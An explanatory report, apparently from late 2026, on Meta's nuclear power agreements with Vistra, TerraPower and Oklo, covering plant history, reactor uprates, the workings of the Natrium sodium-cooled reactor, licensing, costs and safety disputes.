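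A year later, federal agents arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. FirstEnergy and its affiliates had paid about $60 million to a nonprofit that Householder secretly controlled. The money helped elect his allies, pass the bill and defeat a campaign to put it to a public vote. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

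The plants never received the subsidy. Ohio courts blocked the charge just before it was due to start in January 2021, and the legislature repealed the nuclear payments that March. FirstEnergy Solutions had by then emerged from bankruptcy as a separate company, Energy Harbor, which kept both Ohio plants open. In March 2020, it had also dropped its plan to close Beaver Valley, citing Pennsylvania's intention to make power plants pay for their carbon emissions.

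Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor in March 2023 and completed the purchase a year later. POWER Magazine put the deal's value at $3.4 billion.

### Were the plants still at risk in 2026?

Vistra and Meta both presented the new contracts as helping to keep the plants open. Meta wrote that its commitments "ensure that these facilities can continue providing reliable power". Doré said in January that all three plants had been "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020. That description fits Beaver Valley best, because the formal plan to close the Ohio plants had ended in 2019, although the collapse of the subsidy could have revived that plan.

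The Department of Energy used similar language in October, when it offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion for work at the three plants (World Nuclear News, *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates*, 2026). The department said the loan would "preserve" around 4 GW of existing capacity, according to *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements* (DiGangi, 2026).

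But the market had changed since 2018. PJM's capacity price was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year that ended in May 2025. It rose to $269.92 the following year, and then to the price cap of more than $329. If PJM credited Perry and Davis-Besse with their full capacity, their combined capacity income would have risen from about $23 million a year to about $260 million. That increase is larger than the $150 million a year House Bill 6 would have given them.

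A federal tax credit that did not exist when FirstEnergy Solutions went bankrupt now also protects owners of nuclear plants. Since 2024, it has been worth up to $15 per megawatt-hour to plants with low income from electricity sales. The credit shrinks as that income rises and disappears at about $44 per megawatt-hour, before adjustment for inflation. A plant earning $30 per megawatt-hour could get another $11 from the credit. Moldovan cited this "downside protection" as one reason for confidence in Vistra's forecasts.

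Vistra's actions and statements also suggest that it meant to keep the plants running. It bought them well before it had a contract with Meta. In its January filing, it wrote that its planned spending on the uprates included some life-extension work it had expected to do anyway. Burke told investors that selling the existing output to Meta would require no additional spending. There is little sign here that Perry or Davis-Besse would have closed in the next few years without Meta.

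The risk is more serious in the 2030s. The tax credit expires at the end of 2032, and the high capacity prices may not last. Perry's license runs to 2046, almost to the end of its contract, but Davis-Besse's expires in 2037. If Meta's 20-year term starts with the first delivery in December 2027, about half of the Davis-Besse contract depends on a license extension that Vistra doesn't have yet. Extending the life of a 50-year-old, single-reactor plant could be hard to justify on market prices alone. A customer committed until 2047 makes it easier, so the contract probably matters more to whether Davis-Besse runs after 2037 than to whether either plant stays open through the 2020s.

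## How will Vistra get 433 more megawatts from old reactors?

Meta has also agreed to buy 433 MW that Vistra doesn't produce yet. Vistra plans to get it by making four old reactors at its Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley plants generate more heat, and installing equipment that can turn the heat into electricity. The three plants have a combined capacity of 4,048 MW, so the increase is 10.7 percent (433 ÷ 4,048). On its website, Vistra wrongly calls it 15 percent "across the three plants". The company probably reused the figure for the added power's share of what Meta is buying.

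### From more heat to more electricity

A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine that spins a generator. About a third of the heat becomes electricity. The NRC license limits the heat, measured in *thermal megawatts*, because a reactor that produces more heat is harder to cool in an accident. At the one-third ratio, 433 MW of extra electricity would take about 1,300 MW of extra heat.

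The extra heat comes from the fuel. Operators replace part of a reactor's uranium each time they refuel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, they can raise the heat output by loading slightly more enriched uranium or a higher percentage of new fuel. Engineers also arrange the fuel differently so that the extra power spreads across the core and no part overheats.

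More heat makes more steam, and the rest of the plant has to be able to handle it. The high-pressure turbine, which receives the steam first, was built for a certain flow, so a large uprate typically means changing its blades or replacing it. Some of the pumps that return the condensed steam to be heated again will need larger motors. The generator often needs new windings to carry more current, and the transformer that connects the plant to the grid may be too small.

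Vistra can also get more electricity from the same heat by installing modern turbine blades, which extract more energy from each ton of steam. This doesn't require a higher limit on the reactor. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that new turbines and related equipment can add around 50 MW per reactor. Vistra has not said how much of the 433 MW it expects to gain this way.

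### The three classes of uprate

The NRC sorts uprates by how they are achieved, which largely determines their size. The times and costs in the table are Fidlow's estimates.

| Class | Usual increase in heat | Main change | Time | Cost per kilowatt | Approved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | More precise flow meters | 2 to 3 years | About $1,400 | 73, adding about 1,150 MW |
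| Stretch | 2% to 7% | Use of spare margin in the original design | 5 to 7 years | More than $3,000 | 65, adding about 2,830 MW |
| Extended | Above 7%, up to 20% | Major new equipment | Similar to stretch | Similar to stretch | 34, adding about 4,060 MW |

A measurement uprate lets a reactor run at higher power because its owner can measure that power more accurately. NRC rules required owners to assume in their safety analyses that a reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power, in case the instruments were wrong. An owner who installs a better meter on the water flowing into the reactor system can prove that the error is smaller, and the NRC then lets the reactor use most of that 2 percent.

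Fidlow found that stretch uprates often require significant changes to equipment, although the NRC says they usually involve new instrument settings and no major modifications.

### How much can each plant add?

Perry has a *boiling-water reactor*, which makes steam inside the reactor vessel. Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley have *pressurized-water reactors*, in which high pressure keeps the reactor's water from boiling. That water flows through thousands of thin tubes and heats a separate supply of water, which turns to steam. The large vessels that hold the tubes are called steam generators.

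Boiling-water reactors have been easier to uprate. Their designer, General Electric, wrote general guidance for increases of up to 20 percent, and the NRC accepted it, so owners could follow a common method. Pressurized-water reactors have no equivalent guidance. The average boiling-water reactor in the United States now runs at 114 percent of its original licensed heat output, compared with about 105 percent for pressurized-water reactors.

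The *steam dryer*, a metal structure that removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine, is the part of a boiling-water reactor most at risk. Faster steam can shake the dryer until it cracks, so owners generally replace it as part of an extended uprate. In a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators often limit the uprate. Replacing them is so expensive that owners usually choose an uprate small enough to keep the old ones. For either type, the containment building can also limit the uprate, as can the river or lake that carries away the reactor's waste heat.

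All four of Vistra's reactors have already used some of their margin. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists a 5 percent increase at Perry in 2000 and 1.6 percent at Davis-Besse in 2008. Both Beaver Valley reactors gained 1.4 percent in 2001 and another 8 percent in 2006. The 2006 increases added about 70 MW of electricity per reactor, according to *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)* from NEI, the industry's trade group.

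DiGangi reported that Beaver Valley is due to provide 140 MW of the new power. That would increase the plant's present capacity by 7.5 percent. The remaining 293 MW would come from Perry and Davis-Besse, increasing their combined capacity by 13.5 percent. Vistra does not appear to have published the split between the two.

Perry may be able to match the 20 percent uprate that the NRC approved in 2002 for Clinton, an Illinois plant with the same model of reactor, whose output Meta also buys. If Perry went from 105 to 120 percent of its original heat output, it would gain about 180 MW, and Davis-Besse would have to add about 110 MW, or 12 percent. Only a small share of pressurized-water reactors have gone more than 10 percent above their original limit, so Vistra may be relying on better turbines for part of the gain there. It may be doing the same at Beaver Valley, where the reactors would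 reach nearly 118 percent of their original heat output if all the new power came from extra heat.

### What the NRC has to approve

To raise a reactor's heat limit, Vistra must apply for a license amendment and show that the reactor would still be safe. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and running at higher power leaves more of this heat to remove. Engineers must therefore repeat the plant's accident analyses. If a large pipe breaks, for example, the emergency pumps must still cool the fuel in time, and the containment building must withstand the pressure of the escaping steam. Engineers also check whether faster flows would wear out pipes or make them vibrate.

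Under the process the NRC described in 2022, the public has 30 days to comment on an application and 60 days to request a hearing. NRC staff can approve an uprate while a hearing is going on. For an extended uprate, the staff typically publish a draft environmental assessment for comment.

Around 2005, the NRC generally decided on stretch and extended uprates within 12 to 16 months of receiving a complete application, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It now aims for 12 months for an extended uprate, nine for a stretch uprate and six for a measurement uprate. The first two targets are largely untested, because as of February 2026 the NRC had not approved a stretch or extended uprate since 2017 and had no uprate applications under review. It expected several dozen applications by 2030. Fidlow warned of a backlog, because the agency has lost experienced reviewers and will be handling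 license renewals and new reactors at the same time.

### Why the work will take until 2034

Two months before it signed the contracts, Vistra was still studying possible uprates, Utility Dive reported. It initially expected to add about 10 percent to the capacity of its whole 6.6 GW nuclear fleet, starting in the early 2030s. In February, Burke said the company would probably focus on uprates after 2028. He expected Perry's to be finished in 2031 and one more reactor's each year through 2034, World Nuclear News reported. He did not give the order of the other three.

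That is slower than Meta builds data centers, but normal for this kind of work. Vistra has four large uprates to do. Each usually takes five to seven years, so one that began in January 2026 would finish between 2031 and 2033.

Much of the delay comes from having to shut the reactor down to install major equipment. Owners try to do this during refueling outages, since every extra day of shutdown costs them income. A large uprate can involve ten or more major modifications, too many for one outage. A reactor that refuels every two years has only two or three outages between now and 2031.

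Vistra also has to order equipment early because turbines, generators, large transformers and steam dryers take more than two years to arrive, and some suppliers have backlogs of up to five years. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy dominate the supply of turbines and generators for American nuclear plants, and demand for gas turbines is straining the same supply chain. Google's program with Constellation will need similar parts and specialists in the same years.

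PJM must also confirm that the grid can take the extra power. Nationally, projects typically start operating about five years after requesting a grid connection, though several grid operators intend to process uprates faster.

### Will the reactors still have licenses?

The NRC licenses a new reactor for 40 years and can then renew the license for 20 years at a time. All four reactors have had their first renewal. A *subsequent license renewal* would let them run for up to 80 years in total.

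| Reactor | License expires | Expiry after another renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | 2036 | 2056 |
| Davis-Besse | 2037 | 2057 |
| Perry | 2046 | 2066 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | 2047 | 2067 |

The owner has to show that it can manage the aging of parts that are hard or impossible to replace. For instance, the steel reactor vessel becomes more brittle as neutrons strike it, and concrete and electrical cables deteriorate.

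The uprates make little sense without these renewals, especially at Beaver Valley 1. If Vistra finished that reactor's uprate in 2034, it would have about two years to recover the cost before the current license expired. Perry's license might also be too short. If Meta's 20-year purchase of the additional power starts with Perry's uprate in 2031, it will last until 2051, five years after the license expires. The companies have not said exactly when the 20 years begin.

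Vistra said in January that it would start planning subsequent renewals at all three plants. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have filed an application for any of them. NRC rules let a reactor keep running after its license expires, while the renewal is under review, if the owner applied at least five years beforehand. For Beaver Valley 1, that means applying by early 2031.

### What the $4.2 billion federal loan would pay for

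On 5 October 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026), the loan would finance the uprates and the modernization of the three plants, which would support another 20 years of operation. The offer includes an option to finance uprates at Comanche Peak in Texas, where Burke has said the company could add about 200 MW.

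Before Vistra gets the money, it must satisfy technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, which the department did not specify, and then sign final loan documents. Vistra expects Meta's payments to cover the cost of the uprates, Industrial Info Resources reported. But most of that income would arrive after the work was finished, so Vistra needs to borrow or use its own cash until then. A federal loan would put some of the risk on the public.

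Dividing $4.2 billion by 433 MW gives about $9,700 per kilowatt, which is a poor estimate of what the uprates will cost. It attributes the cost of all the modernization work to the new megawatts, although much of that work would help keep the existing 4,048 MW running. Vistra could also borrow less than $4.2 billion, which is the loan's maximum. But the department's program generally lends no more than 80 percent of a project's cost, so total spending could exceed the loan.

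The same problem arose at Monticello in Minnesota, where the utility Xcel Energy combined a 71 MW uprate with work to extend the plant's life. The cost rose from an estimated $320 million to about $665 million. That is more than $9,000 per kilowatt if the whole cost is assigned to the uprate, and much less if part of it is assigned to the life extension.

Constellation's current projects give a better idea of the likely cost. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the program with Google at $4.3 billion for 890 MW. Miller (2026), in *Roundup*, quotes figures from Crain's Chicago Business for the Illinois part. The Miami Herald reported the cost of upgrades at Constellation's Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois.

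| Project | Cost | Added capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation and Google, all 11 reactors | $4.3 billion | 890 MW | About $4,800 |
| Illinois part of that program | $2 billion | 450 MW | About $4,400 |
| Braidwood and Byron upgrades | $800 million | 158 MW | About $5,100 |
| Vistra, if the uprates took the entire DOE loan | $4.2 billion | 433 MW | About $9,700 |

At $4,400 to $5,100 per kilowatt, Vistra's 433 MW would cost roughly $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion, or about half the maximum loan. Vistra could pay more, since it will do most of the work later and equipment prices may rise. Even so, an uprate costs much less per kilowatt than a new reactor. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 MW, or over $13,000 per kilowatt.

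### What past uprates delivered

The 172 uprates that the NRC approved between 1977 and 2021 added about 8,000 MW, as much as eight large reactors. That total includes plants that have since closed, such as Vermont Yankee, which received approval for a 20 percent uprate in 2006. Its owner shut it at the end of 2014 because cheap gas had pushed electricity prices too low for the plant to make a profit. Vistra's contract with Meta protects Vistra from a similar fall in prices.

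Some uprates have damaged plants. At Quad Cities in Illinois, the steam dryers cracked in 2002 and 2003, soon after an uprate of nearly 18 percent, and the owner later replaced them. Fidlow cites Quad Cities as the reason engineers now study vibration at each plant individually. The worst case was Crystal River 3 in Florida, where the owner was preparing for a large uprate. In 2009 workers cut an opening in the containment building to replace the steam generators, the concrete wall cracked, and the reactor never ran again.

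In January 2004, the NRC approved a measurement uprate for Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, but the supplier then found that the new flow meter might not be accurate enough. The NRC restored the old power limit in May, before the plant had used the higher one.

Uprated plants may also break down more often. Higher flows and temperatures wear equipment faster, and poorly executed uprates have led to longer outages and more unplanned shutdowns. If Vistra raised its plants' capacity by 10.7 percent but their average capacity factor fell from 90 to 81 percent, the plants would generate no more electricity in a year than they do now.

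## What is TerraPower's Natrium reactor, and what has Meta agreed to fund?

TerraPower's Natrium reactors, none of which has been built yet, account for about 42 percent of Meta's 6.6 GW, more than either Vistra's plants or Oklo's. TerraPower developed the design with GE Vernova Hitachi and named it after the Latin word for sodium. Natrium would use liquid sodium to carry heat away from the fuel, while Vistra's reactors use water. Sodium lets the reactor run at low pressure, but it burns in air.

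### How a sodium-cooled fast reactor works

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei and keep the chain reaction going. New neutrons move at around 20,000 kilometers per second. Slower neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the reaction, so conventional reactors slow them down with water. Water does this well because its hydrogen nuclei weigh about the same as a neutron, so a neutron that hits one loses half its energy on average.

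A sodium nucleus is 23 times as heavy as a neutron, so a neutron bounces off it and keeps most of its energy. If A is the mass of the nucleus relative to the neutron, then for simple collisions:

average share of energy lost per collision = 2A ÷ (A + 1)²

That gives 50 percent for hydrogen (A = 1) and 8 percent for sodium (A = 23). A neutron needs about 18 collisions with hydrogen to slow down fully, but more than 200 with sodium. In a sodium-cooled core, it nearly always hits fuel or leaves the core before then. A reactor that runs on these unslowed neutrons is a *fast reactor*. Sodium suits a fast reactor because it also absorbs few neutrons and conducts heat roughly a hundred times better than water.

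Fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split uranium-235, so the fuel has to contain more of it. Conventional reactors use uranium with up to about 5 percent uranium-235. Natrium needs *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent and is still scarce.

Sodium melts at 98°C and boils at 883°C. Sodium-cooled reactors usually run at 500 to 550°C, so the coolant stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure. Water in a reactor like Davis-Besse stays liquid at about 300°C only because the plant keeps it at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks there, the water flashes into steam, which can carry radioactive material. The NRC's commissioners wrote in their *Memorandum and Order* on the first Natrium plant that low pressure would leave "no driving force" to spread such material. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, argues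 that low pressure also saves steel, concrete and labor (Koshmrl and Dorgan, 2026, *TerraPower breaks ground on a rarity*).

Even after the chain reaction stops, the fuel gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat at first and about 1 percent a few hours later. For Natrium, which produces 840 MW of heat at full power, that is roughly 50 MW falling to 8 MW. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems that removed this heat, and three reactors melted down.

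Natrium is meant to remove this heat without pumps. Hot sodium rises from the core and cooler sodium sinks to replace it, while air flowing up around the reactor carries the heat away. A second system uses air to cool sodium in the pipes outside the reactor. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core under gravity to stop the chain reaction.

The NRC's independent panel of technical experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the design in November 2025. It concluded that the reactor could shut down safely without electricity or any action by its operators. But it wanted TerraPower to test its models of the natural flow before the plant runs, and to show that nothing would block the long air passages.

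### From the core to the turbine

Natrium's core sits in a pool of sodium. Pumps push the sodium through the core, and heat exchangers in the pool pass the heat to a separate loop of sodium. The plant needs this loop because the sodium in the pool becomes highly radioactive. The loop heats molten nitrate salt, which flows to storage tanks in another part of the site called the *energy island*. There the hot salt boils water, the steam drives a turbine, and the cooled salt goes back for reheating.

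The plant turns about 41 percent of its heat into electricity (345 MW from 840 MW of heat), compared with about a third at a conventional reactor, because its steam is hotter. The advisory committee put the steady output at 336 MW, lower than TerraPower's figure of 345 MW. If the lower figure applies to every unit, Meta's eight would produce 72 MW less than advertised.

Because the turbine is kept away from the reactor, the NRC did not expect a failure in the energy island, which houses the turbine, to affect the reactor's safety. TerraPower can therefore build the energy island more like an ordinary power station. According to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*, Levesque estimated that about two-thirds of the first plant falls under Wyoming's authority instead of the NRC's.

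### How much energy can the salt store?

When a Natrium unit uses its stored heat to go from 345 to 500 MW for five hours, the extra energy is:

(500 − 345) MW × 5 hours = 775 MWh

POWER Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) puts the duration at more than five and a half hours, which would mean about 850 MWh of electricity. Generating a round 800 MWh requires about 1,950 MWh of heat, or a little over two hours of the reactor's full output.

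The reactor runs at constant power, so the plant can recharge only by sending less heat to the turbine. The table shows a day with one five-hour boost, ignoring heat losses.

| Part of the day | Hours | Average output | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5 | 500 MW | 2,500 MWh |
| Remaining hours | 19 | 304 MW | 5,780 MWh |
| **Whole day** | **24** | **345 MW** | **8,280 MWh** |

The operator could also recharge the plant's energy storage quickly. In 2021 PacifiCorp, the utility due to buy the first plant's power, assumed that output could vary from about 100 to 500 MW. At 100 MW, the plant could divert 245 MW to storage and add 800 MWh in just over three hours.

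A data center that uses the same amount of power day and night would be better off with a steady 345 MW than with 500 MW in the evening and less at night. The salt also can't cover a refueling shutdown, since a full charge would replace the reactor's normal output for only about two hours.

Storage is more useful to the rest of the grid, where demand often peaks in the evening as solar output falls. Meta's reactors would supply a shared grid, so their owner could sell more electricity when prices were high. That income might help pay for the larger turbine and the tanks. Neither company has disclosed who would decide when to use the storage or who would keep the extra income.

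### What has Meta agreed to pay for?

Meta's disclosed commitment is to fund early development of only the first two of the eight plants in the headline of TerraPower's announcement (690 MW in total, as early as 2032). It has rights to energy from the other six (about 2,070 MW in total, by 2035).

The companies have not explained what "early development" includes. For a nuclear plant, it usually means finding and testing a site, preparing license applications, adapting the design to the site and reserving manufacturing capacity with suppliers. This work costs far less than construction, and neither company has said that Meta will pay for construction.

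The announcement is also vague about Meta's rights to the electricity. It mentions energy rights only for the six later units, but the 2.8 GW it says the deal could provide to Meta includes the output of all eight. It gives no deadline for Meta to use its rights and doesn't say what happens if Meta declines. In April, Koshmrl and Dorgan wrote more cautiously that between two and eight reactors could be providing power for Meta.

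In August 2026 TerraPower signed a framework agreement with the South Korean company Hyundai Engineering & Construction, which is to build up to eight future Natrium reactors. TerraPower said the agreement would include guarantees on completion, price and performance, to help it get ordinary commercial loans. Lenders are wary of new reactor designs, so guarantees from a large construction company could help a lot. Meta's deal also covers up to eight reactors, but TerraPower did not say that they are the same ones.

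TerraPower's first plant has a single reactor, so the first pair of reactors for Meta would not be an exact copy of it. TerraPower plans to send the NRC a technical report on a two-reactor design, according to *Licensing of the Natrium® Reactor and Construction Update* (Wilson, 2026).

### Have the companies chosen a site?

As of 5 December 2026, TerraPower and Meta do not appear to have announced a site for the first pair of reactors, almost 11 months after they said they aimed to identify one "in the coming months". Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice president of government affairs, told GeekWire in January that the companies were looking "all over the country". TerraPower (2026) mentioned the Meta agreement again on 31 August but gave no location.

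In 2025, before the Meta deal, TerraPower signed agreements with the Utah and Kansas state governments and local partners to explore sites in those states. It has not publicly linked either site to Meta. The companies may have chosen a location privately, since developers often don't disclose a site until they control the land.

The NRC reviews a plant's design and its site, including the earthquake risk and the effects on the local environment. TerraPower can do much of the design work in advance, but it can't complete a construction permit application without a specific site.

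### Progress at Kemmerer

TerraPower is building the first Natrium reactor near a retiring coal plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. None of the reactor's output is part of Meta's 2.8 GW. PacifiCorp has a power purchase agreement for the reactor, according to the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 37049* (2026). For Meta, Kemmerer mainly tests whether TerraPower can build the design and make it work.

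| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| DOE selects Natrium for federal funding | October 2020 |
| TerraPower and PacifiCorp choose Kemmerer | November 2021 |
| TerraPower applies for a construction permit | March 2024 |
| Work starts on non-nuclear buildings | June 2024 |
| NRC authorizes the construction permit | 4 March 2026 |
| Nuclear construction starts | 23 April 2026 |
| TerraPower applies for an operating license | Target: by March 2028 |
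| Operators load the first fuel | Target: 2030 |
| Plant begins commercial operation | Target: 2031 |

TerraPower originally aimed to have the plant running in 2028. By April 2023 it had moved the date to 2030, mainly because of doubts about the fuel supply. TerraPower still gives 2030 as the completion date in its press releases, but Yurman reported that Eric Williams, its chief operating officer, has said the plant will begin delivering commercial power in 2031. TerraPower told the NRC that it expected to finish construction by 28 February 2031.

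The cost is less clear. In early 2021 the developers described a $1 billion project, but by November the estimate was $4 billion, according to ENR's *$4B Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Set for Former Wyo. Coal Site*. Levesque acknowledged in April 2026 that it had risen again because labor and steel cost more, but declined to give a new figure. Journalists have kept using the $4 billion estimate, including Shenk (2026) in *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase* and Meadows (2026) in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) put the cost at $10 billion without giving a source.

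The plant would cost about $11,600 per kilowatt of steady output at a total of $4 billion, somewhat less than the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, and about $29,000 at $10 billion, far more than Vogtle. Levesque says Natrium will compete with gas plants on price. That is hard to believe of the first unit at either figure, so his claim depends on later units being much cheaper.

DOE is paying half the cost of Kemmerer, up to $2 billion, and TerraPower's investors must match it. They have put in more than $2.2 billion since 2022. If the total goes above $4 billion, the investors will have to cover the rest unless DOE adds money. X-energy, which is in the same program, learned in August that DOE would give it a further $1 billion, according to Nuclear News' *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026).

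The construction permit was the NRC's first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, and its first for one without ordinary water cooling in more than 40 years. It only allows TerraPower to build the plant. The commissioners noted that their decision did not "constitute approval of the design", and NRC (2026) stated that the plant would need a separate operating license before it could run. To get that license, TerraPower has to submit its final design and safety analysis.

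Bechtel left in September, just as the main construction was beginning. Meadows reported that Bechtel and TerraPower had failed to agree on terms for the next phase. Bechtel told World Nuclear News that it had been working under an earlier phase of the contract, before it would have taken full responsibility for engineering, purchasing and construction. It will still finish a building where TerraPower will test the sodium equipment.

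As of mid-October, TerraPower had not named a new lead contractor. Kemmerer, a town of about 2,400 people, was preparing for as many as 1,600 construction workers without knowing where many of them would live. Bechtel had been considering about seven proposals for temporary housing when it left. The city gave one bidder until 8 December to decide whether to lease land for the housing.

### What happened at earlier sodium-cooled reactors?

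Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, producing hydrogen, which can explode. It is also opaque, so operators can't see into the reactor to inspect or repair it, as they can with water. These problems have caused trouble at several earlier plants.

| Reactor | Record |
|---|---|
| Fermi 1, Michigan | A loose piece of metal blocked the sodium flow in 1966 and some of the fuel melted |
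| EBR-II, Idaho | Ran for 30 years and passed a test of its natural shutdown behavior in 1986 |
| BN-600, Russia | Has run since 1980, with 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires |
| Superphénix, France | Leaks, other faults and legal disputes kept it shut for much of its life from 1986 to 1997 |
| Monju, Japan | A leak of more than 600 kilograms of sodium caused a fire in 1995; the plant ran only briefly afterward |

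The BN-600 reactor has produced electricity regularly for decades despite repeated sodium leaks. At Monju, a leak released no dangerous amounts of radiation, but it caused a fire that led to a long shutdown from which the project never really recovered. For a company buying firm power, a long shutdown like Monju's is a more likely problem than a nuclear disaster.

TerraPower draws most directly on EBR-II. In the 1986 test, operators disabled the automatic shutdown system and turned off the main pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down without damaging the fuel. Natrium would use a similar metal fuel and rely partly on the same effect. But it would produce more than 13 times as much heat as EBR-II, so TerraPower can't assume it will behave the same way.

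### The dispute over Natrium's safety

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is the design's most prominent critic. He called the Kemmerer plant a "Cowboy Chernobyl" and argued that it had "major safety flaws" compared with conventional reactors. He warns of sodium fires and sudden increases in power, and objects to the containment and the speed of the NRC's review.

Where it can, TerraPower puts two barriers between the sodium and the air, mainly to protect against fires. For instance, a second vessel surrounds the reactor vessel to catch leaks. Using salt also avoids the steam generators of earlier sodium plants, where only a metal wall separated sodium from water. TerraPower and the NRC's staff told the commissioners that existing fire standards were good enough for a construction permit. The staff will review the final fire protection later.

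Sodium can also react with the salt, a hazard that engineers have studied less than the one it replaces. The commissioners called this reaction one of the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards, and TerraPower must report to the NRC every year on its research into the heat exchanger where the sodium and salt come close together. The advisory committee judged the exchanger "one of the least mature elements of the plant".

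Lyman's warning about sudden power increases is based on a real difference between conventional and fast reactors. A conventional reactor needs water to slow its neutrons, so the chain reaction stops if the water is lost. A fast reactor doesn't need its coolant for this, and the reaction could speed up if the fuel melted and packed together. Designers of earlier sodium reactors therefore planned for such an accident. TerraPower intends to show that it is too unlikely for the plant's design to have to account for it.

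The advisory committee agreed with TerraPower that rising temperatures should reduce Natrium's power overall. But it wanted to see how large the margin was, because the calculations depend on how the fuel rods bend as they heat up. It will review TerraPower's case again before the plant gets an operating license. The comparison with Chernobyl still goes too far, because Natrium's core would contain no water or graphite. At Chernobyl, high-pressure water turned to steam and blew the reactor apart, and its graphite then burned.

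The containment dispute is harder to settle. American power reactors normally have a strong, nearly airtight building to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. Natrium would instead use *functional containment*, a series of barriers meant to keep releases within legal limits. It would be the first commercial power reactor to do so, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026).

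Lyman says this leaves the plant without a physical containment structure. The committee described physical barriers with leakage limits and regular tests, much like those of earlier sodium reactors. But it noted that Natrium's barriers could leak more than the earlier ones, and that some outer parts would not have to meet the strictest safety standards. It expected TerraPower to be able to justify this, given the low pressure and the other improvements.

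Lyman's argument about timing is stronger. NRC staff finished their review nine months early, which he blamed on pressure from Congress and the White House. The staff wrote that they "did not come to a final determination" on whether the containment was adequate, and Lyman argues that adding a conventional containment after construction has begun would be "utterly impractical". The NRC credited the faster review to a dedicated team, more audits and shorter paperwork. In TerraPower's *CEO Statement on Final Safety Review of Natrium® Reactor*, Levesque said the result reflected "years of rigorous evaluation".

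The NRC has long allowed companies to start building with a preliminary design, so leaving questions for the operating license is not unusual. It is riskier with a new type of containment, because it could be very expensive if the NRC later required a stronger building. Meta's reactors face the same risk, because to deliver the first pair in 2032, TerraPower would probably have to start building them before Kemmerer had started running, and possibly before the NRC had decided whether Kemmerer's containment was good enough.

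## What does Oklo plan to build for Meta in Pike County, Ohio?

Oklo plans to build up to 1,200 MW of small reactors in southern Ohio, about 100 miles from Meta's Prometheus cluster. Meta has agreed to pay for some of the power in advance. On a November 2026 call, Oklo told investors that the prepayment and a reservation of capacity are binding, but that the agreement does not bind Oklo to build the reactors, according to AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of the call.

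### The site and the building rate

In December 2025, Oklo bought the 206-acre site, which once belonged to DOE. It is next to the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001, at first for weapons and later for power stations. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a nonprofit that finds new uses for land around the old plant, helped arrange the sale. POWER Magazine reported that DOE-sponsored studies had rated Portsmouth among the best places in the country for new kinds of reactor, partly because people there already have nuclear skills.

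Oklo would need 16 of its 75 MW Aurora reactors to reach 1,200 MW. It wants the first phase running as early as 2030 and the whole campus by 2034, but has not disclosed how many reactors the first phase includes. If the reactors came online between January 2030 and December 2034, Oklo would have to finish about three a year. If the first came online at the end of 2030, Oklo would have to finish the other 15 in four years, or nearly four a year.

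Oklo's first Aurora, in Idaho, will take at least three years from groundbreaking to startup on its current schedule. If the Ohio units also took three years each, Oklo would have about 10 or 11 under construction at once. Three or four Auroras a year add less than 300 MW, which is not an unusual amount of new capacity. But each reactor needs its own fuel, tests and trained operators, and Oklo has not yet started up a reactor.

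The staffing estimates are also revealing. In its brochure for Pike County residents, Oklo expected about 35 permanent jobs at each Aurora and another 40 to 50 for every eight units:

(16 × 35) + (2 × 40 to 50) = 640 to 660 jobs

Vistra's Perry plant, an old single-reactor plant with slightly more capacity than Oklo's campus, has more than 600 jobs, so the campus would need about as many workers per megawatt. For Aurora to produce cheaper power, most of the savings will have to come from outside staffing.

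### How does Meta's prepayment work?

Oklo and Meta signed the prepayment agreement on 5 January 2026, four days before they announced it. According to Oklo's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, Meta can prepay for power and provide other funding, and Oklo will use the money to buy nuclear fuel and advance the first phase.

A prepayment gives the developer cash before the plant runs, unlike an ordinary PPA. The customer usually gets its money back as a discount on its bills.

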